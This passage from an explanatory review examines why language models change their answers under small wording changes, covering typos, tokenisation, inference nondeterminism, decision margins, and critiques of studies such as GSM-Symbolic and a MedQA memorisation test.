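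The corrections went both ways, so they don't show that the scores understate the models' ability. For the small English model on ARC-Easy, ParaEval turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. In one of those 149 cases, the model had correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up". When the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it gave them almost equal probability, with the wrong one slightly ahead, so its original success had depended on the phrasing.

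ParaEval also hides brittleness by design, because it uses only the best wording of each option and leaves the model as sensitive to phrasing as before. It measures whether a model can recognise a fact in at least one wording, not in every wording. When Janeiro and colleagues averaged over the wordings instead, the gap on ARC-Easy between their small English and Spanish models was 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 under ParaEval.

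The effect also appears in large models, though the correction made less difference for them. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between English and Spanish for Llama 3.1 70B shrank only from 7.3 points to 6.3. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in ability, since nobody matched that model's English and Spanish training data.

The choice of model judge can also change the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the direct effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Checking an answer against a key is much easier than judging safety, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the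 judge. Their judge also agreed closely with the students. It is therefore probably reliable for that task, but researchers who use a model to judge open-ended answers need to check that the judge isn't causing the instability.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models normally generate text with some deliberate randomness. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

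In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to 10²⁰. A model's output depends on a vast number of additions, and small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it chooses.

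Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers to the same input vary mainly because a server handles requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch changes with demand, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the random order in which a chip's parallel parts finish their work, but the lab points out that a chip repeating the same multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

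To measure this effect, the company gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. When the company replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the replacement took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, soon adopted the method.

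Most differences of this kind are harmless, as with Feynman's birthplace, but some affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and type of chips can all change a model's responses. Models that reason at length before answering are especially vulnerable, because an early difference in rounding can change all the reasoning that follows. Messing cites tests at temperature zero in which these factors made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, about as large as the worst drop that typos caused in GPT-5.

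Removing this randomness would make experiments easier to interpret, but it would not make a model robust. The model would always give the same answer to an identical prompt, but it could still give a different answer if the prompt had one extra space.

### Telling chance from wording

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly under two wordings and incorrectly under two others. With one run per wording, there is no way to know whether the wording or chance is responsible. Repeated runs can settle it, as in this invented example:

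| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run each | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Right answers in ten runs, if wording is the cause | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right answers in ten runs, if chance is the cause | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's results into a part between questions and a part between repeated runs on the same question. Adding wording gives three parts:

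Var(Y) = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between runs of the same wording

A study with one run per wording, such as Brittlebench, measures the last two terms together, so it gives only an upper bound on the effect of wording. Even ten runs leave some noise, as the bottom row of the table shows. On average, the observed variance between wordings equals the true variance between wordings plus a noise term, which is the variance between runs divided by the number of runs per wording. Researchers can estimate the noise term from the repeated runs and subtract it.

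Wording still has an effect in studies that repeat their runs, such as the tests with patients' messages and the trading agent, but its effect on average scores can be very small. Messing combined four prompt variants with repeated runs on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. This fits the steady averages that Hua and colleagues found. The 2.7% can't be compared with the brittleness share, however, because that share describes individual answers.

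Repeated runs reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For the typical model, any number of further repeats could narrow the margin of error by at most 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that improving the prompt and the program that reads the answers corrected systematic errors but left the variation between runs. Researchers should therefore add questions rather than repeats when they want to rank models, though they still need repeats to measure brittleness.

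### Prompts that leave too much unsaid

Some prompts barely explain the task. For example, early studies often had a model classify a film review as positive or negative by giving it little more than the review and comparing the probabilities of those two words. The model could reasonably continue the review instead. If small changes to such a prompt have large effects, this is partly because the prompt is unclear.

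*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten more detailed ones that stated the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average between the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% between the detailed ones. With minimal prompts, the models often gave the permitted answers such tiny probabilities that the choice between them was close to random.

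Clear instructions did not always help. On a set of news articles, all the models did worse with them, and in several cases the results also varied more. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer helped most consistently. All the models were open-weight, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and half were base versions without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Commercial chat models have had that training, so they should depend less on clear instructions and examples.

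A related problem is that people who build products on commercial models rarely write down everything they want. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many at once.

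So vague wording is a plausible cause of changes in open-ended work, where users leave some of what they want unstated. It is a poor explanation for the lower scores on multiple-choice exams with typos, because the prompt contains the question, the options and a request for one letter, and the typos don't change the correct answer.

### Do people change their answers too?

It seems unfair to call sensitivity to wording a defect of models if people are equally sensitive. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open-weight models the same variations of instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. For each text and each version of the instructions, they collected 100 answers from every model and one answer from each of ten people. They then measured how far the distribution of answers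 moved from the one under the original instructions, where zero means no difference.

The average distance was larger for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this doesn't mean that people were more brittle. Two groups of ten people would give somewhat different answers even to identical instructions, while the models' samples of 100 are much less noisy. It is more informative to compare how much the distance varied with the type of change. In the task on offensiveness, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B but only from 0.29 to 0.35 for people. Even this comparison probably makes people look less brittle than they are, because the noise in their answers can hide a small real shift.

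Li and colleagues therefore also ran a statistical test on the human answers. Of the 18 changes, 8 had a significant effect, compared with about one expected by chance. New sets of labels had the clearest effects on people and also changed the models' answers a lot. A finer scale or a different list of emotions changes the question, so these shifts are hardly a failing in either people or models.

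Typos and reversed labels are closer to a true test of brittleness. Li and colleagues conclude that these changes affected people less than models. Still, reversing the order of the labels significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels changed their choice of emotions. Misspelled labels had no significant effect on the ratings of offensiveness, nor did shuffled labels on the choice of emotions.

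Neither task has a single correct answer, and each person saw only one version of the instructions for a task. The experiment therefore shows how a group's opinions shift, not how often one person would switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The order of the options may well sway a reader who is unsure whether a remark is rude, but that does little to excuse a model's error on a science question when a misspelled word caused it.

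## How a small edit becomes a different answer inside the model

A typo changes the tokens a model receives, and the layers that follow can shrink or enlarge the difference. The answer changes if the remaining difference is large enough to overcome the best answer's lead over the runner-up. Experiments on small models support this account, but there is weaker support for the popular idea that typos cause errors by distracting the model's attention. Researchers need a model's weights to measure or alter what happens inside it, so every internal result below comes from open-weight models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For GPT or Claude, the same account is an inference from their behaviour.

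### From letters to tokens

Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare strings stay in several pieces. A typo in a common word usually turns it into a rare string. The table shows how four tokenisers handle "doctor" and "doctro", according to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025).

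| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Some typos don't split a word into several tokens. A tokeniser built from web text may have a single token for "teh", because so many people type it. But these typos can still cause errors. When the researchers changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", 6 of the 14 models they tested got it wrong, although "weak" is an ordinary word with its own token.

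Those 14 models are the best controlled test of what the tokeniser contributes. All have about a billion parameters and the same design, starting weights and training budget, but each uses a different tokeniser. (The one with GPT-4o's tokeniser is not OpenAI's model.) When easy English questions contained noise such as typos and missing spaces, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their original accuracy, depending on the tokeniser. But the model that reads one byte at a time lost 14%, close to the average of 15%, even though its words can't break into unfamiliar pieces. Word splitting therefore can't be the only reason that typos reduce accuracy.

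*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing only how text is split into tokens. A tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. "Cat", for example, could be "c" and "at". The study kept every character of the prompts the same, split the text at random into smaller tokens than usual, and ran three open-weight models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Since only the tokens changed, these losses can be attributed to them. The test was severe because it broke up words throughout the prompt, not just one or two, so a good model can evidently read most words from unfamiliar pieces. On sums with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits differently even raised Llama's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

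Other evidence on splitting is harder to interpret. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on texts in which no word is split, but this is a correlation, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway. *LiteToken* (2026) reports that a typo can produce a token that rarely appears in training. For example, "asssembly" can split into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is a leftover from the merging process. Removing such leftovers from the vocabulary raised accuracy on misspelled questions, but the test used typos chosen to produce them.

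### From tokens to attention

The model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. "Doctor" has one vector, while "doct" and "ro" each have their own, learned from whatever words contained those pieces. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, lets each token take in information from itself and the tokens before it. Each of these tokens gets a weight, and the weights add up to 100%, so a larger weight for one token means less for the rest. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each vector separately.

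Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, argue that the fragments of misspelled words draw attention away from the information that the model needs. They call this attention diversion. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with errors in 10% of the words. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when a letter in each affected word became its neighbour on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when two adjacent letters changed places. Fillers such as "um" made the prompt longer but left accuracy at 84.0%. (GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy to typos, but the test covered only its answers.)

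In one example, keyboard errors increased a maths prompt for Llama 3.1 8B from 48 tokens to 63. The resulting word fragments received 67% of the attention in layers 12 to 15, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem. This example is extreme. With the same rate of keyboard errors, fragments received only 7.7% of this model's attention on average across all layers and benchmarks, and a typical maths prompt grew by about three tokens rather than 15. The average share was higher in the other models, at 9.6% for Mistral, 14.6% for Gemma 2 and 24.1% for Qwen3.5.

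Attention shifts, but that doesn't mean the shift causes the errors. Zhu and colleagues looked at 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, and found that splitting was the best predictor of failure. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of new tokens was correlated with 1.93 times the odds of a wrong answer, compared with 1.26 times for the share of attention on fragments. The benchmark results also don't fit the theory, since Llama lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K as on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, although less of its attention was diverted on GSM8K.

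To test causes, the researchers first reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to unusual tokens. Its accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. They then ran four models on clean versions of maths problems and copied the attention pattern, the vectors of the original tokens, or both into runs on the misspelled versions. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change restored. A minus sign means that accuracy fell even lower.

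| Model | Points lost to typos | Attention restored | Vectors restored | Both restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −41% | 56% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −25% | 25% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | 21% | −50% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the margins of error are wide, and Mistral's −25% and Qwen's −50% could both be due to chance. Restoring both parts gives the model something close to the clean prompt, so it is not surprising that this usually helped. The first column of results is more informative. Giving a model the "right" attention pattern while leaving the broken words in place made three of the four models significantly worse. A likely reason is that a model has to attend to the fragments to work out what the word was. If so, much of the diverted attention helps the model reconstruct the word, and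 removing it takes away the model's best chance of understanding the word.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of splitting from that of a longer prompt. They gave Llama 500 maths problems with either keyboard errors or enough neutral padding to reach the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 64.2% with the errors and 66.2% with the padding, a gap that could easily be chance. With swapped letters it was 68.2%, higher than with padding and barely below the clean score of 69.4%. In the main experiment, swapping letters at the same rate had cut Llama's score on the same benchmark from 69.8% to 42.0%. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, so the harmless fillers are better evidence than this experiment that length isn't the problem.

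### Which word the typo hits

Some typos in maths problems change the correct answer, so the marks lost to them aren't evidence of brittleness. If a typo turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong. In a sample of 237 cases, swapping letters or digits made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when the swap changed a number, and 33% when it didn't. The 33% figure is the better guide to brittleness, since a reader would still understand those problems. Once the analysis controlled for whether a number had changed, the share of attention on fragments no longer helped to predict errors.

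A further experiment put the same kind of typo either in an irrelevant sentence of a maths problem or in the part needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the typos were in the irrelevant sentence, which could be chance, and by 21.0 points when they were in the needed part, although attention shifted towards the fragments in both cases. This causal test of location suggests that diverted attention does little harm by itself, and that accuracy depends more on whether the model can still recover the information it needs.

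The number of new tokens an edit creates is also a poor guide to how much it harms accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95% of 100 clean maths problems. Errors typical of scanning software created more new tokens than swapped letters did, but the model still scored 91% with them, compared with 79% with the swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar tokens. Another possible reason is that swapped digits leave no sign of an error.

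### Whether later layers repair the damage

Models do repair many typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", after one important word in the definition was misspelled. It used only definitions that each model had already answered correctly without the typo. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 still got 86% right, the 9-billion version 93% and the 27-billion version 95%.

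To find where the models repair typos, the researchers looked for neurons (individual units in the feed-forward networks) that were more active when the text contained a typo. The typo "Youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", so a neuron might be reacting to the extra token rather than the misspelling. They therefore also gave the models correctly spelled words split in unusual ways, such as "y" and "oung", and selected neurons that responded more to typos than to correct text with either the usual or the unusual split. Many of these neurons were in the early layers in Gemma and in the late layers in Llama and Qwen, and all the models had some in the middle layers.

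In the smallest Gemma model, switching off all the selected neurons (0.5% of the total) lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had no such effect. This is causal evidence that the neurons matter, but not that they specialise in typos, because accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. In the two larger Gemma models, the loss on clean text was also at least as big as the loss on misspelled text. The neurons probably help the model recognise words in general, which a misspelling makes harder.

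Tsuji and colleagues also found that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) spread their attention more widely when a prompt contained a typo. This is compatible with the idea that fragments capture attention, because the two studies measured different things. If a typo causes a head that focused on one key word to divide its attention between that word and two fragments, its attention becomes more spread out and the fragments' share rises.

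In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its training. At each stage they gave it programming tasks in their normal form, split into tokens in an unusual way, and with typos, and measured how far these changes moved the vector at the end of the prompt. The movement shrank during training, though never to zero, in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The last layer only rescales the vector from the one before, so the growth there may be largely a change of scale. The shrinkage in the other layers suggests that training teaches a model to treat different versions of a text more alike, even though nobody set out to train this one to do so.

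The widest comparison of edits is *How Perturbations Propagate* by Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026). They applied six kinds of edit to Wikipedia passages and measured the effect on four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and two small Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows how much GPT-2's output changed when they altered 5% of the text, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different output).

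| Edit | Change in output |
| --- | --- |
| Random characters | 0.54 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 |
| Random words | 0.21 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 |

Altering 5% of characters affects about 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵), whereas altering 5% of words affects only 5% of them, so the greater damage from typos at these rates doesn't show that one typo does more damage than replacing a whole word at random. The internal measurements have a similar problem. Typos changed GPT-2's vectors more than the other edits did, but a typo that adds a token also moves every later token along by one place, so the measurement partly compares vectors for different words, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

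Replacing or shuffling tokens keeps the number of tokens the same, so for these two edits the researchers could put the clean output of one attention head at a time back into the disturbed run. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to produced the most recovery, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.60 between copying and recovery. Restoring a head's output tests the causal effect of that head, but the link between copying and recovery is a correlation across heads, and the heads that copy more may have more influence in general.

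### How far the scores can move

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the end of the prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use a Taylor expansion to estimate how much the probability of an answer changes between two prompts with the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for the two prompts at some layer, and let P(y | h) be the probability of the answer y given the vector h. Then:

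log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, a list of numbers that says how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in each element of h₀. The dot means that one multiplies each element of g by the matching element of the difference and adds up the results. It follows that the change can't exceed the length of g times the length of the difference:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

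Liu and Chu measured these quantities in 11 open-weight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In later layers, the gradient was smaller but the distance between prompts was larger. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance rose from almost 0 to about 70. The upper limit therefore rose too. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image-recognition network, whose early stages pull pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They conclude that language models push similar prompts apart instead of clustering them, which makes it hard to keep the answers the same.

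The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to the same length before comparing them in the image network, but used the raw distances for the language models. Vectors in language models usually get longer from layer to layer. If two vectors both become ten times as long, the distance between them grows tenfold, even if their directions don't change. Two prompts that both end in "Answer:" also start with the same vector at that last position, so the distance there can only grow. A fairer test would use scaled vectors and check whether prompts with the same meaning end up closer together than prompts with different meanings.

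The expansion assumes that the two vectors are close enough for a straight line to approximate the model's behaviour between them. A distance of 70 puts that in doubt, and Liu and Chu say that the approximation may introduce errors. A high upper limit also makes a large change possible without making it likely. For example, with a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a difference of (0.2, 0.6), the limit is 0.2, but the predicted change is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0, because the two effects cancel. Within each family of models, those with higher limits tended to be more sensitive to wording, but this is again a correlation.

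Liu and Chu also ran a causal test in which they replaced the vector for one prompt with the vector for the other partway through the model and let the remaining layers run as usual. Without the replacement, the average gap in the log-probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5 4B was 2.49, so one prompt made the answer about 12 times as probable as the other. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 three quarters of the way. This confirms that the difference in wording reaches the answer through these vectors, as it more or less has to, but it doesn't show that the layers push the prompts apart.

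### Many small changes that add up

The formula is closely related to the linear argument about adversarial images from the first section. Suppose a weighted sum has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, each change adds only 0.001, but together they add 1. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 0.03.

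In Liu and Chu's formula, the elements of the gradient act as the weights, and a vector in a language model can have thousands of elements. People don't choose typos to match the gradient, so many of a typo's effects should cancel, but an attacker can look for an edit whose effects add up. This would explain why most small edits don't change the answer, even though a determined search often finds one that does.

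Chan and colleagues compared deliberately chosen replacement tokens with random ones in the same positions. They picked the positions at random, used the gradient to estimate which 50 tokens would most damage the model's predictions, tried them all and kept the worst. With 5% of tokens replaced, the chosen tokens changed GPT-2's output by 0.25 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.18 for the random ones. The other five models gave similar results. Because the positions were the same, the choice of token must have caused the difference. Neither kind of replacement preserves meaning, however, so the experiment measures the effect of searching for damaging tokens rather than brittleness as defined here.

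The gradient-based attack on GPT-2 also shows a limit of the linear argument. At a replacement rate of 30%, random tokens raised the model's average prediction error from 3.9 to 8.5 (on a logarithmic scale), and the attack with 50 candidates per position raised it to 11.0. With only the top candidate, the error reached just 8.9, partly because the attack skips a position if the candidate doesn't help. The gradient is good at producing a shortlist but poor at picking the best replacement from it, because swapping tokens is a large change and a linear estimate is less reliable over large changes.

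### When two answers change places

Whether a shift in the scores changes the answer depends on the decision margin, the gap between the best answer's score and the runner-up's. With two candidates, A and B, and a margin of d in favour of A, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The table shows the effect of an edit that lowers d by 0.2.

| Margin before | Probability of A | Margin after | Probability of A | Top answer |
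| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.1 | 47.5% | Changes to B |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.8 | 69.0% | Still A |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 2.8 | 94.3% | Still A |

In the first row, B goes from 47.5% to 52.5%. If the software always takes the most probable token, this shift changes the answer from A to B every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the user gets A in 47.5% of cases instead of 52.5% and would hardly notice. So the same change inside the model can look like severe brittleness or almost none, depending on how the software is set to choose tokens.

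Margins may also explain why hard questions are less stable than easy ones. When two options score almost equally, the margin is small and almost any edit can change the answer. This fits the hand-graded results in the previous section, where Gemma 2 was much less stable on graduate-level science questions than on school-level ones.

A shift that affects all the options equally doesn't change the model's answer. If A is more probable than B and both become 12 times less probable, A is still ahead. Liu and Chu's average gap of 2.49 covers only the correct option, and they found gaps of similar size for wrong options, so some of that gap may reflect shifts that don't change the answer. Several of their prompts end right after the last option, without indicating that a letter should come next, so the problem that distorts log-likelihood scoring can arise here too.

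### How one token changes everything after it

When a model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single change can alter everything that follows. Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs are left from three boxes of 12 after five break. If it starts with "3 × 12 = 36", it can then subtract 5 and get 31. If a slight shift in the scores makes it start with "12 − 5 = 7", it will probably multiply the 7 by 3 and get 21, unless it corrects the mistake.

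A small edit is more likely to change the top token at some step in a long answer than in a short one. If the edit had a 0.5% chance of changing the top token at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one change in a 200-token answer would be 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Most such changes are harmless differences in phrasing.

Some ways of splitting text into tokens do affect whether the answer is right. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B maths and programming problems, split each one in several ways, and always took the most probable next token. The more splits they tried, the more problems the model solved at least once, and it solved some of the programming tasks only with an unusual split. On easier problems, unusual splits could lower its performance. Each problem's text was identical every time, so changing the token boundaries alone was enough to turn a wrong answer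 into a right one or the reverse.

Writing a longer answer may also help a model to recover. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, all three models kept more of their performance on unusual splits when they wrote a free answer than when they had to pick an option immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, kept 90.3% on free answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. The researchers suggest that the model can build on its own output, which it writes in normal tokens. The two groups of benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

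## How training makes models depend on surface form

Training rewards any cue that helps a model predict the right answer, including cues that stop working when the form of a question changes. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. It probably explains some brittleness, but the best-known evidence, a 2024 test with altered maths problems, is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Experiments on how open-weight language models compare rivers and how image-recognition networks recognise the outline of a cat give better evidence, although they did not test commercial chat models.

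Suppose the more famous of two rivers is also the longer in 90% of the comparisons in a model's training text. A model that always picks the more famous river is right 90% of the time without knowing any lengths. Training changes the weights to reduce errors, so the model learns about lengths mainly from the 10% of comparisons it gets wrong. If a test contains only pairs in which the less famous river is longer, a model that still picks by fame gets every pair wrong.

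Training could make a model depend on surface form in three ways. The model may memorise particular test questions, recognise a fact only in familiar wording, or use patterns that do predict the answer but that people don't notice.

### Maths problems with new names and numbers

Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer should do well on the published question and worse on a new version that takes the same steps to solve.

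Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested this on 25 models. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. New numbers change the correct answer, so these edits don't preserve meaning, but the method of solution stays the same. In a harder version, they also added a clause that didn't affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

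| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models probably imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason logically.

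The drops in the middle column are small for a test with only 100 original questions. A model that gets 88 of 100 right has a 95% margin of error of about six points (1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100) = 0.064), so chance could explain Phi-3.5-mini's loss of 5.9 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested each model separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. The original table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, although the counterparts' scores on the original questions differ by 17 and 13 points.

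In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that anyone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so the variation in scores is a sign of weak reasoning. They also accepted that the drops in score are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their own significance test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, which leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Their argument about understanding is fairly convincing when only the names change, but less so when the numbers change, because even someone who understands a problem can make arithmetic mistakes.

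The new numbers also tended to be larger. In the paper's example template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that these larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. If the other templates are similar, larger numbers explain most of the model's overall drop in accuracy.

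Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that the numbers were indeed larger. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and compared each question with its own variants, a more sensitive test than comparing two averages. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of them it was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the size of the numbers. Another, Phi-2, showed no drop when it wrote a program to do the calculation, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose results they could not explain better than by patterns learned in training.

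### The clause about small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses lowered performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended answer is 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did worse with such clauses, by a statistically significant margin.

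But a sensible reader might also assume that the question mentions the small kiwis because they don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, tested this possibility on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never released, so the replication used 945 new ones written by Opus 4.6. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which could be chance.

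The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the replication used the version that was current when the original study came out. That model lost 32 points in 2024 but almost nothing on the filtered clauses, so the improvement must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI. However, the filter may have kept clauses that are unusually easy to dismiss, and 117 questions are too few to detect a loss of a few points. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from unclear questions, like some of the effects of vague prompts described earlier.

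### Medical questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by removing the answer that a model might remember. They took 68 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice.

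All six models answered fewer questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how many. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons about medicine should not be affected, because the clinical reasoning is the same.

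Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" changes the reasoning a question requires. In the original version of one question, a model only has to judge "Reassurance" better than the alternatives, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, and exam writers make wrong options plausible on purpose. No doctors took both versions, so nobody knows how many marks people would lose. A model that had never seen the questions might do just as badly. A better test of memorisation would make the same replacement in questions written after the models' training had ended. If memory is the cause, the loss should be much smaller there.

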